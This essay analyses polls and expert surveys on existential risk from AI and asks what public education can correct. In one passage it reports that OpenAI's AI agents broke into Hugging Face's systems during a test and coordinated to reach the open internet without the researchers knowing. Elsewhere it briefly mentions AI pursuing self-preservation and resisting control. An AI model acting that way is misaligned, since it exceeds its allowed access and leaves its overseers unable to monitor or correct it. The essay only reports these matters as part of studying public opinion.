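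Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, and their answers can reflect the stakes as well as the odds. A person who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone can sensibly be very concerned, just as a homeowner insures against a fire she does not expect. The question's wording, that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, is also easier to accept than a prediction that it will. The 73 per cent therefore includes people who think a catastrophe unlikely. The 38 per cent who were very concerned are close in number to the 37 per cent who chose Politico's two gravest answers, but nothing shows that the two groups are the same kind of people.

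Stricter wording produces lower figures. In Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27 per cent of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The figures are lowest when respondents must weigh AI against other dangers. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), British adults were asked to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years without seeing a list, and an estimated 9 per cent named AI.

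| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, U.S., September 2026 | 73% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Politico, via The Express Tribune, U.S., September 2026 | 63% |
| The risk is significant or destruction is almost certain | Politico, via The Express Tribune, U.S., September 2026 | 37% |
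| There is a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | ABC News, U.S., October 2026 | 33% |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | Jain, U.S. voters, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is one of up to three likeliest causes of extinction, from a list | YouGov, U.S., August 2025 | 16% |
| AI is one of the three likeliest causes, without a list | Rethink Priorities, UK, 2024 | 9% |

The low figures at the bottom of the table are consistent with the high ones at the top. If everyone thought AI posed a moderate risk but nuclear war, climate change and pandemics posed greater ones, every respondent could agree with Politico's statement and none would choose AI from YouGov's list. In YouGov's poll, 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic.

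The table mixes countries and years, so some of the decline from top to bottom may come from events. American surveys from 2023 provide a fairer comparison. YouGov asked 20,810 U.S. adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, estimated that 22 per cent of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9 per cent within ten years. It also estimated that 4 per cent considered AI the most likely cause of extinction. Both surveys covered the same country in the same year, so most of the difference between 46 and 4 per cent must come from the questions. The deadline in the question also matters, since far fewer people thought extinction likely within ten years than within 50.

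Simply naming AI in the question may raise the figure. When YouGov asked Americans in another survey about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, 41 per cent were concerned. Since AI is a technology, at least as many people should worry about technology in general as about AI. Yet in a 2026 YouGov survey that named AI, more than 41 per cent of both liberals and conservatives were concerned. The surveys were separate, so news may explain some of the difference, but the result resembles the earlier car experiment, in which people underrated causes of failure that were left out of the diagram.

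Wording also affects what people want done. When Politico offered two options, 48 per cent chose a pause, on the grounds that AI is already "good enough", and 31 per cent chose continued development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47 per cent preferred to slow down, while only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many of the people who chose Politico's pause might have chosen a slowdown if Politico had offered one.

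### Agreement without priority

A person can agree that AI might end humanity but rarely think about it. For that person, the issue has low salience, meaning it doesn't come to mind readily or matter much compared with other issues. Politicians have reason to care about salience because voters who support a safety law but choose candidates on other grounds put little pressure on them.

In 2023, most Americans in a Rethink Priorities survey worried little about AI in daily life, and few ranked it as the greatest threat to humanity. Its British survey a year later had similar results. Climate change came to mind for 58 per cent of respondents, nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction for 42 per cent, pandemics for 37 per cent, and AI for 9 per cent, about the same as natural disasters.

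In the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the British press was full of warnings about human extinction. But YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that only 18 per cent of Britons said their first thought about AI was of humanity's survival, while 50 per cent thought first of effects on everyday life, such as jobs. Jobs still worried many Britons in 2026, when King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* found that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic impact and one in five thought it would create civil unrest.

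In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered U.S. voters, which ran from May 29 to June 3, 2026, 27 per cent thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25 per cent of voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high, which leaves about 2 per cent who thought it likely and put AI in their top two.

That is roughly 1 in 14 of the voters who thought extinction likely. Among all other voters, about 4 out of 73, or 1 in 18, put AI in their top two issues. The percentages are rounded, so the true difference could be smaller or larger, but voters who expected AI to end humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue. This counts against the campaigners' argument that belief leads to political pressure. Persuading more people that extinction is likely would do little to make AI a leading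 issue if the new believers behaved like the existing ones.

Respondents could pick only two issues, however, so someone who cares a good deal about AI may still have put the cost of living and health care first. The poll also preceded the incidents and warnings of that summer and autumn, so AI may now be a higher priority. It does show that many people can believe AI is dangerous while very few treat it as a top priority.

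Voters who care about AI may not know how to vote on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted Democrats to handle AI better, 21 per cent trusted Republicans, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Voters may give AI low priority because they see no effective remedy, as fear-appeal theory would predict, but the poll did not test that explanation. They might also do so because they expect other problems to affect them sooner.

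### Differences between groups and countries

Concern about AI has begun to follow party lines in the United States. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61 per cent of liberals were concerned in 2026 that AI would end humanity, up from 42 per cent in 2023. The share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 per cent. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll of September 18–21, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. ABC found that 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction from AI.

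Liberals and conservatives may have switched places since 2021, when O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that conservatives were warier of AI, although most of their questions were not about disasters. Kahan's theory would lead educators to fear a partisan divide, but this one has opened because liberals became more concerned, and more than four in ten conservatives still share that concern.

The Politico poll suggests that Trump and Harris voters are less divided over the most extreme answer. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the answers by 2024 presidential vote. It found that 17 per cent of both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The two groups differed mainly over "significant" risk, which 17 per cent of Trump voters and 26 per cent of Harris voters chose.

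Such gaps can be misleading. When YouGov gave people three choices from a list of possible causes of extinction in August 2025, 18 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent of Democrats chose AI, which made Republicans look more worried. But 56 per cent of Democrats had used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans, so Democrats had fewer left for AI. The six-point gap could also be chance, since the sample included only 286 Republicans and 406 Democrats.

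Age makes a more consistent difference, with younger adults more pessimistic. In the AP-NORC poll, 70 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60 per cent of those aged 60 and over. ABC found that 65 per cent of adults under 30 considered AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans, especially young adults, had become less favourable towards AI after two years of improving attitudes. On YouGov's list, 21 per cent of people under 30 and 11 per cent of those aged 65 and over picked AI as a likely cause of extinction.

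The best recent evidence from outside the United States comes from Politico's September poll, which also covered Canada, the UK, France, Spain and Germany. Public First questioned more than 2,000 people in each of these countries. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55 and 65 per cent, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while between 22 and 33 per cent thought the risk very low or non-existent. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* puts the United States, France, the UK and Canada near the top of the range. Support for a pause was highest in the UK, at 51 per cent, and lowest in Germany, at 45 per cent.

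Americans stood out in how many thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The figure was 17 per cent in the United States and 12 per cent on average across all six countries, which implies an average of about 11 per cent in the other five. Differences of a few points between countries mean little, because a word such as "moderate" may sound stronger in one language than in another. All six countries are also wealthy and Western, so the results are no guide to opinion in China or India.

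### What the answers can and cannot show

The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points for the Politico poll and 3.5 for Quinnipiac's. It accounts for the chance that the sample differs from the population, but not for the effects of wording, which were many times larger in these polls, or for the possibility that people had no opinion until they were asked.

Many people may have had no opinion about AI's effect on society. When Reuters and Ipsos asked about it, 39 per cent called it negative, 11 per cent called it positive, and the other half were not sure or did not answer. In ABC's poll a month later, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good, so almost everyone took a side. The questions were not identical, but opinion is unlikely to have settled so completely in a month. More plausibly, people who are unsure will choose an answer if the pollster makes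 it hard not to.

People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. In an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov survey of 1,770 U.S. adults, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). A majority also expected AI to destroy humanity one day, so at least a tenth of respondents accepted both statements. Those beliefs are compatible, since people could use a fairly stupid system to do terrible harm. The 61 per cent is harder to reconcile with Rethink Priorities' 2023 estimate that 67 per cent of Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people. Some people may have changed their minds in two years, but it seems likelier that many would have agreed with either statement.

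A few answers do not reflect a view about AI. When YouGov gave Americans a list of possible causes of human extinction, 3 per cent chose a zombie apocalypse as a likely one, so a result of 3 or 4 per cent on such a question may consist partly of jokes and careless clicks. The broadcaster DW reported a study in which one in three Americans regarded an apocalypse of some kind as personal and imminent. Some of the 17 per cent who told Politico's pollsters that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity may likewise expect the world to end whatever the cause.

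A single poll also cannot show why people are worried. Answers about extinction can change quickly with the news. YouGov found that the share of Britons who listed nuclear war among the most likely causes of extinction rose from 43 to 61 per cent after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, while the shares for other causes hardly changed. In the same series, only 5 per cent listed AI in 2016, and YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) recorded a jump after ChatGPT appeared and prominent researchers warned of extinction. The two events came within months of each other, so the series cannot separate the effect of using the technology from that of hearing experts' fears about it.

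In a YouGov survey of 1,110 U.S. adults from late 2024, summarised by MarketingProfs, 36 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. This difference may not be an effect of education, because respondents rated their own knowledge, and those who worry about AI may read more about it because they worry. Age could also explain the difference. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 80 per cent of adults under 30 said they understood what AI is at least fairly well, compared with 48 per cent of those aged 65 and over, and younger adults were also more likely to pick AI as a cause of extinction.

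## Where experts and the public differ, and what counts as accurate

Polls show how worried people are about AI disasters, but not whether they worry too much or too little. That depends on how large the danger is, which educators usually learn from experts. A doctor can tell a smoker that he underestimates his risk of lung cancer because doctors roughly agree on the risk, but AI experts do not agree about catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 per cent, with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. A teacher who taught a class to accept either estimate would be teaching something the other expert considers almost completely wrong.

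### How far apart the two groups are

Experts are generally more hopeful about AI than the public. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is based on surveys of 5,410 U.S. adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences.

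| What respondents said | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| They are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
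| They are highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| They worry more that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | about 60% |

The public was more worried than these experts about jobs in general but less worried about truck drivers' jobs, and the two groups had similar views on regulation. An educator who wanted the public's views to match the experts' would have to reduce the first worry and increase the second.

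The experts' average also depends on who counts as an expert. 63 per cent of male experts but only 36 per cent of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Among experts at universities, 60 per cent had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at companies. McClain and colleagues could not weight the answers to match the field because nobody has reliable figures on who works in it. Choosing conferences that attracted more women could therefore have made the experts' average more pessimistic.

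Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University asked about disasters more directly in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. Each participant saw 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

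On average, the public rated risk at 35 and benefit at −5, while the experts rated risk at 19 and benefit at 15. The public's overall rating was −20 and the experts' was −4, so even the experts were slightly negative. Some of the widest gaps were over the likelihood of disasters. The experts rated the likelihood that AI "destroys humanity" at −76, while the public rated it at −20. For AI that humans can no longer control, the experts' rating was −24 and the public's was +18. But the experts saw more risk than the public did in AI that divides society or "knows everything about me".

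These answers probably don't reflect careful thought. The public rated the destruction of humanity at −43 overall, less than halfway from neutral to the worst possible rating, and rated AI that supervises people's private lives even lower, at −51. Few people who thought about it would prefer extinction to surveillance. Participants had up to 75 ratings to give and typically finished in about ten minutes, so many may have given quick reactions, as Brauner and colleagues acknowledge. The expert group also has a weakness, because 62 of its 119 members described themselves as well informed or as having basic knowledge, not as experts.

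### Whether the public gives risk more weight

People can disagree about a technology because they disagree about how risky it is, or because they disagree about how much a given risk should count. To study the second possibility, Brauner and colleagues used regression to estimate how strongly the benefit and risk that people perceived in AI were each associated with their overall verdict on it. Among the public, each extra point of perceived benefit went with a verdict 0.70 points higher, and each extra point of perceived risk with a verdict 0.36 points lower, so risk counted about half as much as benefit. Among the experts, the figures were 0.62 and 0.20, so risk counted about a third as much.

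Suppose experts and the public both rate an AI system for dispatching ambulances at 40 for benefit and 90 for risk. If the public counts risk half as much as benefit, its overall score is 40 − 45 = −5, and it opposes the system. If experts count risk a third as much as benefit, their score is 40 − 30 = +10, and they support it. The two groups agree about what the system would do, so neither has made a factual mistake that a lesson could correct.

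The real difference is smaller than in this example, which leaves out the constant in each equation. The constant is the verdict of someone who rates both risk and benefit as neutral, and it is lower for the experts (about −10) than for the public (about −4). With the constants and exact weights included, the ambulance system scores about −8 among the public and −3 among the experts, so both groups are slightly against it.

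In this study, the public's more negative average verdict on AI came from differences in how risky and how useful each group thought AI would be, not from the weights. Putting the public's average ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' equation gives −20, the same as the public's own verdict. Better information might change those beliefs, although the study does not show which group's beliefs were closer to the truth.

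In both groups, people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, but the correlation was much stronger among the public (−0.64) than among the experts (−0.30). The affect heuristic would produce this pattern if laypeople relied more than experts on a general feeling about AI to judge both its risks and its benefits. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Bao and colleagues with a similar result, in which 41 per cent of AI scientists but 21 per cent of the public saw both high risks and high benefits. Educators could teach people that a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous without telling them how dangerous AI is.

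### What experts say about catastrophe

The most widely cited estimates come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent, but some researchers gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. A campaigner who quotes the mean and a sceptic who quotes the median would both be reporting the survey accurately, although the mean is about three times the median.

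AI Impacts ran the next edition in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10 per cent of the 19,874 invitations received a response, and the analysis covered 1,580 people. The median rose from 5 to 10 per cent, and the mean rose to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion could have doubled the median.

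Wording affects experts as well as the public. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the date by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

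The survey probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists much higher figures from three people who work or have worked at these companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent and gave no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these figures would make no sense, because they cover different periods and Williams's assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

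O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities, arguing that such questions treat them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. In mid-2024 they instead surveyed 4,260 researchers with an open question about the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only about 3 per cent of the answers concerned existential risk, and another 4 per cent concerned keeping AI under control or aligned with human values. Malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent) and misinformation (9 per cent) were more common.

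Part of this objection is persuasive. Someone with no idea of the chance of extinction will still produce a number if they have to give one, and the average will look more precise than it is. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, maintains in the organisation's *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. Either way, the 3 per cent does not contradict the 10 per cent, because a researcher can think extinction has a 1 in 10 chance and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The public's answers showed the same gap between calling a danger real and ranking it first.

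A third approach is to let experts respond to each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only those they knew about. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no additional precautions. The figure was about 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and about the same for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With pragmatic precautions, both fell to 12 per cent.

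"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cause losses that large, so these estimates are weak evidence about the risk of extinction. They may also be too high, because many participants volunteered, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments.

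After three rounds, the participants still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They had read each other's reasons, so unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments does not seem to fully explain the disagreement.

Field nevertheless thinks that unfamiliarity is a large part of the explanation. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that humans could always switch off a misbehaving system. People in the other saw future AI as an agent that might resist control. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with concepts from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 per cent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals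 would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

Field infers that better communication should begin with these concepts, which applies the deficit model to experts. But respondents rated their own familiarity, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary of AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship programme. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so if unfamiliarity discredits the sceptics' view, it should also count a little against the view of the most worried.

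### How experts have misjudged the pace of progress

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, and experts have not done well on them. In the AI Impacts surveys, the experts' estimate of when machines would outperform people at every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Nobody yet knows which date is closest, but an educator who taught the 2022 estimate would have had to change it to a date 12 years earlier the following year.

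In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, set up a panel that allows a stricter test, because it asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions precise enough to score later. In 2026 the institute said recent results on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what systems can do, suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

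These errors are mainly a reason to put less trust in any single expert figure. They don't show that experts also underestimate the chance of catastrophe. Someone could misjudge how soon AI systems will do advanced mathematics and still be right about how dangerous they will be. Faster progress would leave less time to make systems safe, but people who misjudge the speed of a technology may also overestimate or underestimate its dangers.

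### What education can correct

Claims about AI disasters include settled facts, contested forecasts and value judgements, and a single incident can prompt all three. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. According to a Bloomberg analysis published in Greek by Insider.gr, the researchers running the test did not know about the break-in while it was happening, and hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. These are facts, but whether such behaviour will ever lead to a catastrophe is a contested forecast, and how much risk of catastrophe people should accept in return for better medicines is a value judgement.

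Education can correct mistakes about facts, such as the belief that an OpenAI employee ordered the attack or that it never happened. What experts believe is also a matter of fact. A teacher can show that about half of the researchers in a large survey put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, though she can't show that their estimates are correct. This would correct people who think that no serious researcher worries about extinction or that all of them expect it. A consensus message about the danger can therefore be accurate as a report of what experts believe.

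How much risk a society should accept is a value judgement, and expertise in machine learning gives nobody special authority over it. Saeri and colleagues observe that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks, but those frameworks reflect people's decisions about what to tolerate. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That preference depends on how much they value AI's possible benefits as well as on how dangerous they think it is.

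The greater weight the public gave to risk in Brauner's study is therefore not an error, and may even accurately reflect the public's situation. In Pew's surveys, 76 per cent of experts but 24 per cent of the public expected AI to benefit them personally, and the Delphi panel judged AI users and the wider public to be the groups most vulnerable to its risks. People who expect few of the benefits and much of the harm have good reason to give the harm more weight. Education can still help them see the drawbacks of a choice, for example by explaining which medical uses a strict rule would delay.

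Accuracy is hardest to judge for forecasts. Some people reasonably argue that the experts' average is a usable standard here too, because governments have to act on some estimate and may otherwise end up following whoever is most confident. According to the Bloomberg analysis, nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is the best attempt to find out, because the institute asks for specific predictions and scores them. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and earlier research found that superforecasters had stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. An average can also help show which views are extreme. About three-quarters of the researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey put the chance of catastrophe below 25 per cent, so the 17 per cent of Americans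 who told Politico's pollsters that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity are far from what most researchers believe.

This argument works better for governments than for teachers. A government can plan for a 10 per cent chance without claiming that the figure is true, but a teacher who marks other answers wrong is making that claim. The teacher first has to choose between the median and the mean, between the 2023 survey and the 2024 one, and between AI researchers and superforecasters. The superforecasters' record does not settle that last choice, because it comes from questions that had answers within a few years, and nobody can build up a record of correct predictions about human extinction.

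Agreement does not make a figure accurate either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. The 10% in the title matches the median of the 2024 survey, but the models learned from human writing, so they are not an independent check on human opinion.

A teacher can correct unjustified confidence. Someone who is sure that AI will destroy humanity, or that it won't, can learn that specialists' estimates run from almost zero to almost certain, and that the median doubled between two surveys. Yampolskiy and LeCun would both object to that lesson, since each thinks his arguments justify near-certainty. But if two students understand both men's arguments and one puts the chance at 2 per cent and the other at 30, the teacher has no good reason to mark either wrong.

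## What followed when experts addressed the public

Experts disagree about AI catastrophe, but some warn the public about it, often directly through interviews, books and social media posts. If information changes beliefs outside the laboratory, as advocates of education assume, public opinion should change after these warnings. Researchers and pollsters have recorded what followed the celebrity warnings of 2014, a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026, and warnings by employees of AI companies in September 2026. They had no comparison group of people who had not heard the warning in any of these cases.

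### Existential risk on Twitter

In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, Neri and Cozman (2020) used Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 to find out when people began to associate AI with risk. They found that Twitter users mostly portrayed AI risk as existential, an image that became popular after the last quarter of 2014. They concluded that experts who took public positions, "instead of actual disasters", had so far driven public perception of AI risk.

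They based this conclusion on when the posts appeared and what they were about. In December 2014, for example, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. But they did not trace how the idea passed from one user to another, which they say would take a network analysis. The attribution to experts therefore depends largely on timing, and other things happened at about the same time, such as the January 2015 release of *Ex Machina*, a film about a robot that deceives people to escape. Hawking had also voiced similar fears in May 2014, months before talk of existential risk became popular, so a famous scientist's warning does not seem to have been enough by itself.

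The conclusion also partly reflects the period, which had no large AI disaster to compete with the experts for attention. The closest events were accidents such as the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in U.S. share prices, and few people thought of these as AI. The Twitter data suggest that an idea about AI risk can spread without a disaster, but they cannot show whether a disaster would have changed opinion more.

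Twitter posts are also a poor measure of what people believe. Twitter users are not representative of the public, a few popular accounts can set off thousands of posts, and someone who shares Hawking's warning may be agreeing with it or mocking it. Another study, *Tweeting AI* (2018), found that posts about AI were more positive than Twitter posts in general, and that laypeople's posts were more positive than experts'. It covered about 200,000 posts by 33,000 users from February 2017, more than two years after talk of existential risk had taken off.

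The two findings are compatible, because people may seldom discuss AI's risks but think mainly of extinction when they do. The cheerful tone may also come from how the researchers chose the posts. *Tweeting AI* covered one month and only posts with one of four hashtags, which enthusiasts and companies probably used more than worried people did.

Opinion outside Twitter seems to have changed little, since in 2016 only 5 per cent of Britons listed AI as a likely cause of extinction. So the warnings may have influenced what people who discussed "AI risk" meant by it, without convincing many others that extinction was likely.

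The people who publicly warned about AI from 2014 to 2018 may also not have been experts in it. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, calls them "prestigious commentators", meaning intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs with undeniable expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI. If the warnings spread because these people were famous, we can learn little from the episode about what AI specialists could achieve by explaining the subject.

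### A book talk at Harvard

Unlike Wilson's pilot, the Harvard study measured people's beliefs both before and after they heard the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a public lecture on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

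Kestin was supposed to make the conversation two-sided, and he raised objections he had collected beforehand. One was that large language models learn from human writing and may therefore interpret human goals and values better than earlier kinds of AI.

About 180 people attended. The first survey had 129 respondents and the second had 113, and the researchers could match responses to both for 89 people. Kestin and Soares adapted their main question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey and told participants to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Participants chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and the researchers used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages.

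The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent. Most people did not move at all: 29 chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 gave the same answer twice. People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
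| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing before. The last row covers only ten self-described experts, two of whom changed their answers, so the fall there could easily be due to chance.

The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them. Kestin and Soares calculated a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis fits the data than another. They compared the best-fitting hypothesis, that each change had a 29 in 35 chance of being upward, with the hypothesis that up and down were equally likely. The ratio is (29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵, or about 3,734 to 1. This doesn't show why people raised their answers, and the ratio would be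 the same if all 29 had done so to please the speaker.

A comparison group would have helped with that problem, though it was not needed to rule out the effect of outside news, since the two surveys were only an hour apart. The audience knew what Soares believed, and the second survey repeated the first survey's questions, so people could easily guess which change he hoped to see. Anonymous answers reduce this demand effect but don't remove it. If a second audience had heard a speaker argue that the danger was exaggerated and had also raised its estimates, the rise would have had more to do with spending an hour on the subject than with Soares's arguments.

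Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. If all 40 had kept their original estimates, the average rise among the 129 people who took the first survey would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The audience had also chosen to hear about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, the audience's mean estimate was about three times the AI researchers' 16.2 per cent, although the added assumption of unimpeded development may explain part of the gap. Also before the talk, 93 per cent of the matched participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls using the same statement, 70 per cent of U.S. voters and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed. The study therefore provides little evidence of how a sceptical audience would react.

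Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an interest in showing that the talk worked. Kestin also took part in the event. Their involvement doesn't make the numbers wrong, and their paper discusses most of the weaknesses described here, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the book would be more convincing.

Even if the talk did change people's minds, it may have persuaded them without teaching them much. Kestin and Soares call the changes "belief updates", partly because people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17 to 28 per cent. They take this as a sign of greater clarity, but a persuasive speech would also leave people surer of its conclusion, whether or not it was right.

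The rise in confidence is a reason to doubt that the audience's understanding became more accurate. People who had heard only a little about the subject gained the most confidence, 0.80 points on average, after an hour on the question. Specialists' own answers to it range from almost zero to 99 per cent. A newcomer who learned how much specialists disagree might reasonably have raised her estimate but become less sure of it.

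The way the groups moved apart is also hard to explain as learning. Before the talk, people who knew the subject well and newcomers to it gave similar estimates, but afterwards the newcomers' estimates were higher. If the talk had taught newcomers what well-read people already knew, the two groups' estimates should have stayed close. Perhaps the well-read had once been just as impressed by the arguments and had later come across counterarguments.

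This comparison depends on people's ratings of their own knowledge, which they gave only after the talk. People who were surprised by the arguments may have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which would make newcomers seem to have changed their views more than they did.

The survey could have tested for learning by also asking people to explain one of the objections Kestin raised, or to say what most AI researchers believe. A follow-up a month later would have shown whether the new estimates lasted. The study is fair evidence that a talk can raise a receptive audience's estimates for at least a few minutes, but it provides no evidence that the new estimates were more accurate.

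### The warnings of September 2026

A much larger audience heard warnings that September. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on social media and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the post had 153 million views in its first 36 hours, though one person can account for several views. A few hours later, Evan Hubinger posted his estimate of more than 10 per cent, and Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

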